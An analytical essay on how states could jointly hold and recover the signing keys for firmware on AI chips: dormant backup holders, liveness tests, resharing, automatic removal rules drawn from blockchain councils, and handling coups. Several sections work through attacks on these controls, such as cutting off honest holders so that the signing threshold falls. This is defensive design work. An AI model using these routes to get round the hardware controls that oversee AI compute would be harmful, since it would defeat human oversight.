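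A chip also has a harder time than Liquid detecting when the regular holders have gone silent. Liquid's timelocks depend on Bitcoin's public ledger, whereas a chip receives only the data its owner lets through. An owner who blocks all updates for 60 days can make a chip treat the regular holders as gone, even if they are signing every week. For the same reason, a chip can't reliably give the regular holders a chance to object. *SoK* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) describes a wallet system from the company Safe in which a recovery agent proposes new signers and the existing ones can cancel the change during a delay. With chips, the owner could block the cancellation. Before signing anything, the dormant holders would have to check for themselves whether the regular holders are still active, and the regular holders would have to send any objections to the dormant holders.

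It therefore makes sense to limit what dormant signatures can do. If the dormant group can approve any firmware, three captured members are as dangerous as five captured regular holders. The group might also sign an update just as a regular quorum reassembles and signs a different one, and the two groups have no members in common to prevent this. If the group can only extend the current firmware for another 90 days, the worst it can do is keep old rules in force longer. An extension provides more time but doesn't restore signing. To restore it, the group also needs the power to replace missing holders, perhaps only with successors the treaty has already named.

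The regular holders could sign the extension in advance. IANA has a similar procedure for periods when its staff or officers may be unable to meet. It produces extra signatures early, locks them away, and hands them to Verisign as each one falls due. For chips, the regular holders could encrypt a signed extension and divide the decryption key among the dormant group, which could then release that extension but not sign another. This wouldn't work for Petrie's off-switch, which doesn't accept licences signed in advance.

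States could also use recovery shares to protect their own spare copies, as IANA does. Each state would encrypt a copy of its share and keep it in a second vault, and members of the recovery group would each hold a piece of the decryption key. Neither a thief in the vault nor a dishonest recovery group could obtain the share without the other. But losing the decryption key would make the copies useless, as happened at StakeHound. After a coup, the recovery group would also have to decide which government was entitled to its help.

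### How recovery opens new paths for abuse

Becerra Sanchez and colleagues compared 77 recovery systems, most of them for cryptocurrency wallets. They conclude that measures to prevent permanent loss often create new ways to abuse a system. A helper who can restore access can also collude with a thief, give in to threats, or fall for a false request. The descriptions of 22 systems mention collusion, but only eight mention coercion. They consider the second figure a lower bound, because researchers rarely include coercion in formal models. Coercion may be the most important risk when the key holders are states.

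They also found that designers say little about what should happen after a recovery. In 46 of the 77 systems, the owner ends up with the same secret or an equivalent one. This is fine if the original was lost in a fire, but if it was stolen, the thief's copy still works. Restoring a lost share from a backup in a chip scheme has the same weakness. If anyone might have copied the old share, the holders should reshare the key or sign a new table of signers, then replace any recovery shares that the incident exposed.

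Becerra Sanchez and colleagues warn that an old fallback key may still give access after the main key has moved to a quantum-resistant algorithm. If a dormant holder signed nothing for 20 years and the chips still accepted its original key, an attacker would need to break only the old algorithm.

There is much less evidence about how people behave during a recovery than about the cryptography. Only three of the 77 systems surveyed had a user study, and only one had evidence from operational use. In one of the studies, 18 people each gave physical shares to five confidants and later had to collect three of the shares. They managed it, but arranging the handovers could take days or weeks, even among friends with nothing at stake. None of the studies tested people under threat or in a legal dispute. The survey covers financial technology rather than treaties, so its counts can't be used to estimate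 how often a dormant state would abuse its position. It does give a reviewer a good list of abuses to look for.

### Who could serve as a dormant holder

A neutral state has guarded buildings, its own police and a reason to protect its reputation. But its neutrality lasts only as long as the rival powers believe in it. After Switzerland adopted the European Union's sanctions in 2022, Russia said it no longer considered the country neutral. A large trading partner could threaten tariffs, and a neighbour could make more serious threats. Spies may also compromise the equipment. For decades the CIA secretly owned Crypto AG, at first jointly with West German intelligence, while the Swiss company sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world. A neutral holder should therefore not buy its signing device from a domestic company merely because the country is neutral.

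An international body belongs to no single state, and its members could write its duties into the treaty. They could also withhold its funding, as the United States did when it stopped paying UNESCO in 2011 over the admission of Palestine. If the body's governing board has to approve each signature, the states that caused the deadlock may be able to block this one too. Rivals will fight over who heads the body if that person can decide alone. The country that hosts its office also controls its electricity, visas and street access.

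Courts are used to deciding between rival claims and giving reasons, which would help when two governments both claim a share. But a national court usually follows its own government on which foreign government to recognise, so it can't be neutral on the most important question. An international court avoids this problem but has few means of protecting itself. The United States has imposed sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which can cut them off from banks and technology suppliers. Courts can also take far longer than a 90-day firmware lifetime to reach a decision, as they did in the dispute over Venezuela's gold.

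Private individuals, like IANA's volunteers, would cost little and be hard to organise against one another, but each lives under a government that can arrest them. Keeping their names secret would make them harder to pressure, but states could then hardly judge whether they were independent.

Since each candidate has a different weakness, a mixed group is harder to pressure than five neutral states that all depend on the same export market. For each alliance, the reviewer can list the regular holders it includes and the dormant holders it could pressure. In a 5-of-7 scheme with a 3-of-5 dormant group, an alliance is dangerous if it can withhold three regular signatures and obtain three dormant ones. It could stop signing, wait out the delay, and then pass an update that the other four regular holders could not block.

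## Detecting and replacing holders who have gone silent

Backups restore signing after a scheme has lost too many holders. Replacing each holder soon after its loss makes that less likely to happen, and can matter more than the initial choice of k. Suppose each holder in a 5-of-7 scheme has a 5% chance each year of losing its share, independently of the others. If nobody replaces lost holders, the chance that a given holder still has its share after ten years is 0.95¹⁰, or 59.9%, which leaves a 40.1% chance of loss. Signing continues only if at most two holders have lost their shares:

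- none: 0.599⁷ = 2.8%
- exactly one: 7 × 0.401 × 0.599⁶ = 12.9%
- exactly two: 21 × 0.401² × 0.599⁵ = 26.0%

These add up to 41.7%, so the chance of deadlock within ten years is 58.3%.

If the group instead replaces lost holders at the end of every year, a deadlock takes three losses in the same year. The chance of at most two losses in a year is

0.95⁷ + 7 × 0.05 × 0.95⁶ + 21 × 0.05² × 0.95⁵ = 99.62%.

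The chance of ten such years in a row is 96.3%, which leaves a 3.7% chance of deadlock. Lowering k can't reduce the risk as safely. Without replacement, the ten-year risk is 29% at k = 4 and still about 10% at k = 3, which is low enough that two separate groups could approve conflicting updates.

| How often the group replaces lost holders | Chance of deadlock within ten years |
|---|---|
| Never | 58% |
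| Every five years | 35% |
| Every two years | 11% |
| Every year | 3.7% |
| Every six months | 1.0% |
| Every three months | 0.3% |

For the shortest intervals in the table, halving the interval cuts the risk to about a quarter. This is because three losses are about an eighth as likely to fall within any one interval, but there are twice as many intervals.

These figures assume that the group notices every loss and can agree on a successor. At a 5% yearly loss rate, the group would need three or four successors in a decade, and choosing each one could start a diplomatic fight. The figures also leave out wars and other causes that remove several holders at once.

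### What a test can prove

The simplest way to find a lost share is to ask its holder to sign something harmless. Base, a blockchain network, requires the members of its security council to sign a message at regular intervals and to report a suspected loss of access immediately. The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which gives blockchain addresses readable names, has an eight-member council that can cancel malicious proposals if four members sign. In January 2026 it asked its members to sign empty transactions. According to *Security Council*, a post on the ENS forum, four signatures arrived within two hours and all eight in under two days. If the test had stopped at four signatures, it would not have shown whether the other four members still had their keys.

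With a threshold signature, one holder can't produce a complete signature alone, so the group can test five holders at a time. Two overlapping groups of five cover all seven. The test message needs a format that no chip would accept as firmware, and holders should sign it with the same devices and procedures they use for real updates.

A separate key for proving that a holder is still active would be more convenient but would prove less. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026) describes a system for passing on cryptocurrency after its owner's death, in which the proof-of-life key is not the key that controls the assets. A thief with the proof-of-life key can therefore keep blocking the inheritance after the owner has died. Similarly, a state with a separate proof-of-life key could keep passing tests for years after a fire had destroyed its share.

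A challenge with a deadline also shows how quickly a holder can respond. If no answer arrives, the holder may have lost its share, refused to reply, or lost its network connection. An earlier version of the inheritance system treated silence as enough evidence of death, and *Baryonic Keys* adds a physical check. States could add one too, by sending officials to the silent holder's capital before replacing that holder.

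Public ceremonies like IANA's test more of the system, because witnesses can see whether the right people turn up, the safes open and the devices work. Rival states could each hold a ceremony at home with foreign observers, although this would test only the people and equipment present.

None of these methods can show that a holder is free from coercion. A device computes the same signature whether its operator is a loyal official, an official held at gunpoint or a soldier who has seized the building. A captor has reason to pass every test, since a holder that fails may lose its place in the scheme. Passing a test also does not show that the holder will sign the next real update.

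### Replacing a key in the chip's table

With a multisignature, the holders replace a lost key by changing the table of signers. In a 5-of-7 scheme that has lost one holder, the process has four steps:

1. The successor generates a key pair on its own device, publishes the public key and signs a test message to prove that it has the private key.
2. The remaining holders draft firmware with a higher version number and a table that lists the successor instead of the lost holder.
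3. At least five of the six remaining holders sign the draft. The successor's signature doesn't count yet, because the chips still use the old table.
4. Each chip checks the signatures against its old table, installs the firmware, and uses the new table from then on.

Petrie and Aarne suggest that acceptance of an update could depend on conditions other than who approved it. It would be useful to require five members of the new group to sign the change as well. The old table would then disappear only after the new group had proved it can reach a quorum.

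A chip that is offline while holders are replaced may later reject valid updates. Suppose the group replaces three of its original seven holders over several years. A chip that spent those years in a warehouse recognises only four of the current holders, so it rejects every update they sign because it needs five signatures. If the states have archived every update that changed the table, the chip can catch up by installing them in order, since each has five signatures that the previous table recognises. This fails if any of those updates has a final installation date that has passed. Table changes therefore need a very late date or none, which makes an abandoned draft of one especially dangerous.

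The warehouse chip also still trusts the retired keys. Porechna (2026) points out in *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* that a leaked multisignature key stays leaked until somebody changes the public key. An attacker who collects five of the original seven private keys, perhaps from discarded devices, can take over any chip that still has the original table. Holders should therefore destroy their keys when they leave, and inspectors should watch old chips install the current table before they return to service.

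### Resharing a threshold key

With a threshold signature, the public key on the chip stays the same, and the holders can issue new shares without ever putting the private key together:

1. At least five current holders take part. Each draws a random curve whose value at zero is its own share, and sends every member of the new group one point on that curve.
2. Each new member combines its five points, using fixed weights, into a single new share.
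3. The new group signs a test message and checks the result against the unchanged public key.
4. The old holders erase their old shares, including every spare copy.

The order of the last two steps matters. If the old holders erase their shares first and one of the points was wrong, the key may be permanently lost. But until they erase the old shares, an attacker can recover the key by collecting five shares from either set.

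A chip that was offline during a resharing needs no update. The danger comes from old shares that survive. If the group replaces one lost holder and the other six erase their old shares, the one that remains is harmless. Leftover shares from different resharings can't be combined, so even ten years of them reveal nothing. A forgotten copy in each holder's second vault is much more serious, because those copies all come from the same set and can be combined. Other states can't easily verify that a holder has erased every copy. If they suspect that five shares from the same set survive, they have to move to a new key pair, which requires a chip update and is impossible on an off-switch with hardwired keys.

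The holders can also reshare on a schedule, even if nobody is missing. Suppose a spy has a 1% chance each year of copying any given share. Over ten years without resharing, the chance of collecting five of seven is about 0.014%. If the holders reshare every year, the spy has to copy all five in the same year, which is about 7,000 times less likely over the same ten years. Resharing makes a stolen copy useless, but a spy who still has access to the holder's device can copy the new share too.

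Both methods normally need enough remaining holders to form a quorum, so the treaty should require the search for a successor to begin after the first loss, when a 5-of-7 scheme can still tolerate one more.

### Rules that remove silent holders automatically

States might argue for months about whether a silent holder is gone. Some cryptocurrency designs avoid such arguments by removing silent holders automatically. Hacking Distributed's *Paralysis Proofs* (2018) describes three business partners who wanted every payment to need all three signatures, but didn't want to lose their bitcoin if one of them died. Ordinary secret sharing can't provide both, because if two partners can spend the money when the third is missing, they can also pretend the third is missing, which makes it a 2-of-3 scheme.

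In 2019 Zhang, Daian and colleagues, in *Paralysis Proofs*, offered a solution that makes the accusers prove the absence. The partners give a secure processor a key that can also move the money, and program it to use the key only in a fixed procedure:

1. Two partners accuse the third of being gone, and the processor signs two transactions.
2. The first places a tiny amount of bitcoin on the public ledger. The accused partner can spend it immediately, but the processor's signature for spending it becomes valid only after about 24 hours.
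3. The second transaction gives the two accusers control of the whole fund, but is valid only if it also spends the tiny amount.
4. If the accused spends the tiny amount first, the second transaction becomes void. Otherwise the accusers can submit it after the delay.

The processor doesn't need to determine whether anyone is alive, or even read the ledger. Zhang and colleagues tested both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network, and the procedure worked as intended. However, it is mainly a remedy for lost keys, because a partner who refuses to approve payments can still answer every accusation and stay in the group.

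Zhang and colleagues also show how a rule for shrinking a group can go wrong. Suppose four players need a majority, which means three signatures, and the fourth player disappears. All three remaining players now have to agree, so each has a veto. If the rule then asks for a majority of three, two players can act without the third, who loses that veto. Zhang and colleagues would therefore leave the requirement at three signatures. This is debatable for AI chips, because the accidental veto lets one holder obstruct the search for a successor. But a lower threshold also makes forgery easier, so the remaining holders should have to sign any reduction.

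Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, can automatically remove members of its Security Council who have been inactive for three months and eight days. The council and the Optimism Foundation must both approve upgrades to the network's contracts. According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*, the council had 13 members in November 2026 and needed ten signatures to give its approval.

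Optimism's *Safe Contract Extensions* describes a contract that records when each member last signed a transaction. Members can also contact it directly to show that they are active. If a member does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger their removal. The contract then sets the signing threshold to 75% of the remaining members, rounded up.

| Council members | Signatures needed | Members who can block |
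|---|---|---|
| 13 | 10 | 4 |
| 12 | 9 | 4 |
| 11 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 8 | 3 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 or fewer | The Foundation takes over | – |

The last row is the most worrying for a scheme among rivals, because the Foundation group that takes over the council already has to approve every upgrade. After the takeover, five of the group's seven signers could approve an upgrade without the ten council members previously required as well.

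The contract ignores signatures beyond the number required, so a diligent member who usually signs last may look inactive. It also counts new members as active before they have signed anything, so somebody has to test their keys separately. The deadline is slightly longer than a 90-day firmware lifetime, so chips might lock down before the rule removes anyone.

Optimism's *Liveness Module* (2026) acknowledges that hostile members could defeat the original version by proving that they were active while blocking everything else. The newer version tests the whole group. A designated fallback owner issues a challenge, and the group must reply with a full quorum of signatures. If some members are blocking legitimate decisions, the honest members can refuse to sign the reply, and the fallback owner takes over. The Foundation's groups use the newer version, but the council still had the old one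 in November, according to L2BEAT.

In a 5-of-7 chip scheme with a fallback owner, any three holders could force a handover to that owner by refusing to answer its challenge, because the other four could not meet the signing threshold. The blockchain project Optimism assumes that the fallback owner is honest and better protected than the group, and concedes that there can't be an endless chain of ever-stronger fallbacks. Rival states would have trouble agreeing on even one fallback owner.

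Two details of the newer version would still be useful for chips. Optimism's *Safer Safes* requires the time allowed for a reply to be at least twice any delay the group imposes on its own transactions, since the reply must also wait out that delay. A treaty should similarly allow for the time governments need to authorise a signature. The specification also warns that a takeover can make old, cancelled transactions valid again. The first update after any recovery should therefore have a higher version number than every outstanding draft.

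### Cutting holders off so that they look absent

An attacker can abuse automatic removal by blocking a holder's reply. In a simple version of Zhang and colleagues' system, the secure processor contacts the accused partner directly, so anyone who controls the network can delay the reply and have a living partner removed. Zhang and colleagues instead use a public blockchain, because its many connected computers make messages hard to block. For its *liveness guard*, Optimism rates an active member's inability to prove its activity as a critical failure. AI chips are more vulnerable than either system because a chip's owner controls which messages reach it.

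Suppose a 5-of-7 scheme removes any holder that doesn't answer a challenge within 60 days, then resets the signing threshold to the smallest whole number above two-thirds of the remaining holders. An attacker who has captured three shares needs two more, but can instead cut off three of the four honest holders until the scheme removes them. Four holders then remain, the threshold falls to three, and the attacker has enough shares to sign.

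| Honest holders removed | Holders left | k | Further captures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The attacker promptly answers the challenges sent to the three captured holders, so those holders seem the most reliable in the group. After the third removal, the attacker can approve any update. On Optimism's council, an attacker with six keys could do the same by silencing five other members until the contract removed them, which would cut the number of signatures needed from ten to six. Blocking five people from a public blockchain for more than three months would be very hard, but the attacker wouldn't need to steal the four additional keys required to reach the original threshold.

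If k stayed at 5, the forgery would cause a deadlock, since only four holders would remain. Requiring a quorum of the current group to sign every removal is better. An attacker who cuts off three honest holders at once then can't remove anyone, because only four holders can sign. The attacker has to isolate them one at a time and deceive the honest holders who are still connected. The first two removals each need two honest signatures, and the third needs one. Any of those signers could expose the attack by calling the supposedly missing government. Replacing each holder instead of shrinking the group keeps the scheme at 5 of 7, although the attacker may then try to choose the successors.

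A government is harder to isolate than a computer because it has embassies, satellite links and couriers. The most plausible exception is war, when an invader could cut a capital's communications and then request that government's removal as a key holder on the grounds that it had stopped answering. An embassy may not be able to sign for its government, but it can testify that the government still exists. The treaty could make such testimony enough to stop a removal.

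### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

The threshold k can also fall on fixed dates, without anyone checking who has gone silent. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of a company whose bitcoin needs signatures from two of three executives. After a year, any one executive can move it, and after five years the chairman can do so alone, in case a plane crash has killed all three.

To find out when such a schedule makes sense, Ray and Saraswathi extend their fixed-threshold model. They multiply the owner's chance of having enough keys, p(τ), by e^(−λt), where t is time and λ is the rate at which the owner loses access. They multiply the attacker's chance, q(τ), by e^(−γt). They find that the threshold should fall over time if both chances decline, whatever the two rates. If only the owner's chance declines, through gradual loss of keys, they find that the threshold should stay the same.

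This follows from how the model represents loss. When the attacker's chance stays constant, the expected loss at time t is

V × [1 − e^(−λt) × p(τ) × (1 − q(τ)/2)].

Every threshold's benefit shrinks by the same factor, e^(−λt), so the threshold that is best at the start remains the best.

Shares that disappear one by one behave differently, because high thresholds fail sooner. With a 5% yearly loss rate and no replacement, the chance that seven holders can still sign after ten years is 42% at k = 5 but 90% at k = 3. Suppose each holder's chance of capture stays at 5% throughout, and a forgery is 1,000 times as bad as a deadlock. The best threshold is then 5 after one year, still 5 after five years, and 4 after six. Loss alone can therefore justify a falling threshold. Under Ray and Saraswathi's own measure of loss, the best k for these holders also falls, from 4 after one year to 2 after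 ten.

Ray and Saraswathi also consider an attacker whose access grows over time, for example because the owner uses the keys often. They conclude that the threshold should rise if the attacker's access grows faster than the owner's fades, and fall if it grows more slowly. Their formula doesn't support the second claim. If the owner's access fades at 10% a year, the attacker's grows at 1%, and the threshold changes once, after five years, the formula with their example values (a = 1 and b = 2.5) raises the threshold from 79% of the keys to 85%.

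For AI chips, lowering the threshold over time is a poor substitute for replacing lost holders. The threshold, k, falls even if all seven holders are still active, so an attacker with four shares only has to wait for it to reach 4. A lower threshold also makes conflicting updates easier to pass. Replacing lost holders every year resets each holder's chance of being missing to zero, which removes the main reason for lowering k.

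### When two governments claim the same share

After a coup, whoever has the signing device can pass every test, so tests can't show which government is entitled to use it. Optimism restricts its automatic rule to lost keys and inactive members and leaves bad faith and other matters of judgement to its governing bodies. A treaty among states needs a procedure for these cases before one arises. The procedure could be to suspend the holder, wait, decide who is entitled to sign, and issue a new key.

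To suspend a holder under a multisignature, the others sign an interim table that omits the disputed key and leaves k at 5. Five of the other six have to agree, so two supporters of the new government can block the suspension. It takes effect on each chip only when that chip installs the interim table, which may take a full firmware lifetime. With a threshold signature, the others can reshare the key among themselves, and the disputed share becomes useless once enough of them have erased their old shares. In both cases the group becomes 5 of 6 and can tolerate only one more absence, so the suspension has to be temporary.

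A fixed 30-day wait would outlast many failed coups, such as the 1991 Soviet coup and the 2025 attempt in Benin, which both collapsed within days. If the holders renew 90-day firmware every 30 days, the wait wouldn't by itself cause a lockdown. During the wait, the group could sign security patches and extensions of existing rules, but no new limits, so that nobody could use the suspension to pass a rule the missing state would have opposed.

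The treaty should also name who decides between the claimants and by what test. Recognizing whoever controls the territory is the fastest test, but it rewards successful coups. The other holders may vote according to their alliances, and a court may take years, as in the dispute over Venezuela's gold. The decision therefore needs a deadline, such as 180 days. If there is no decision by then, a substitute that the states chose in advance could take the disputed seat until the dispute is settled.

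A replacement holder shouldn't give any bloc enough signers to act alone. ENS's *Renewal of the Security Council* applies a similar rule, under which no jurisdiction may have four signers, the number needed to act. In 2026 ENS considered replacing an inactive member with someone who would preserve this balance. According to ENS, the final vote also covered a new contract for the council. States should vote on a replacement separately, so that a dispute over something else doesn't leave the seat empty.

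Whoever wins the dispute should get a new key or share, even if the winner is the original government after a failed coup, because the plotters may have copied the old one. The winner signs a test message, and the others restore the group to seven holders with a new table or another resharing. In a multisignature scheme, chips that have been offline since before the coup will still accept the disputed key. Their operators should have to install the interim table before using them again.
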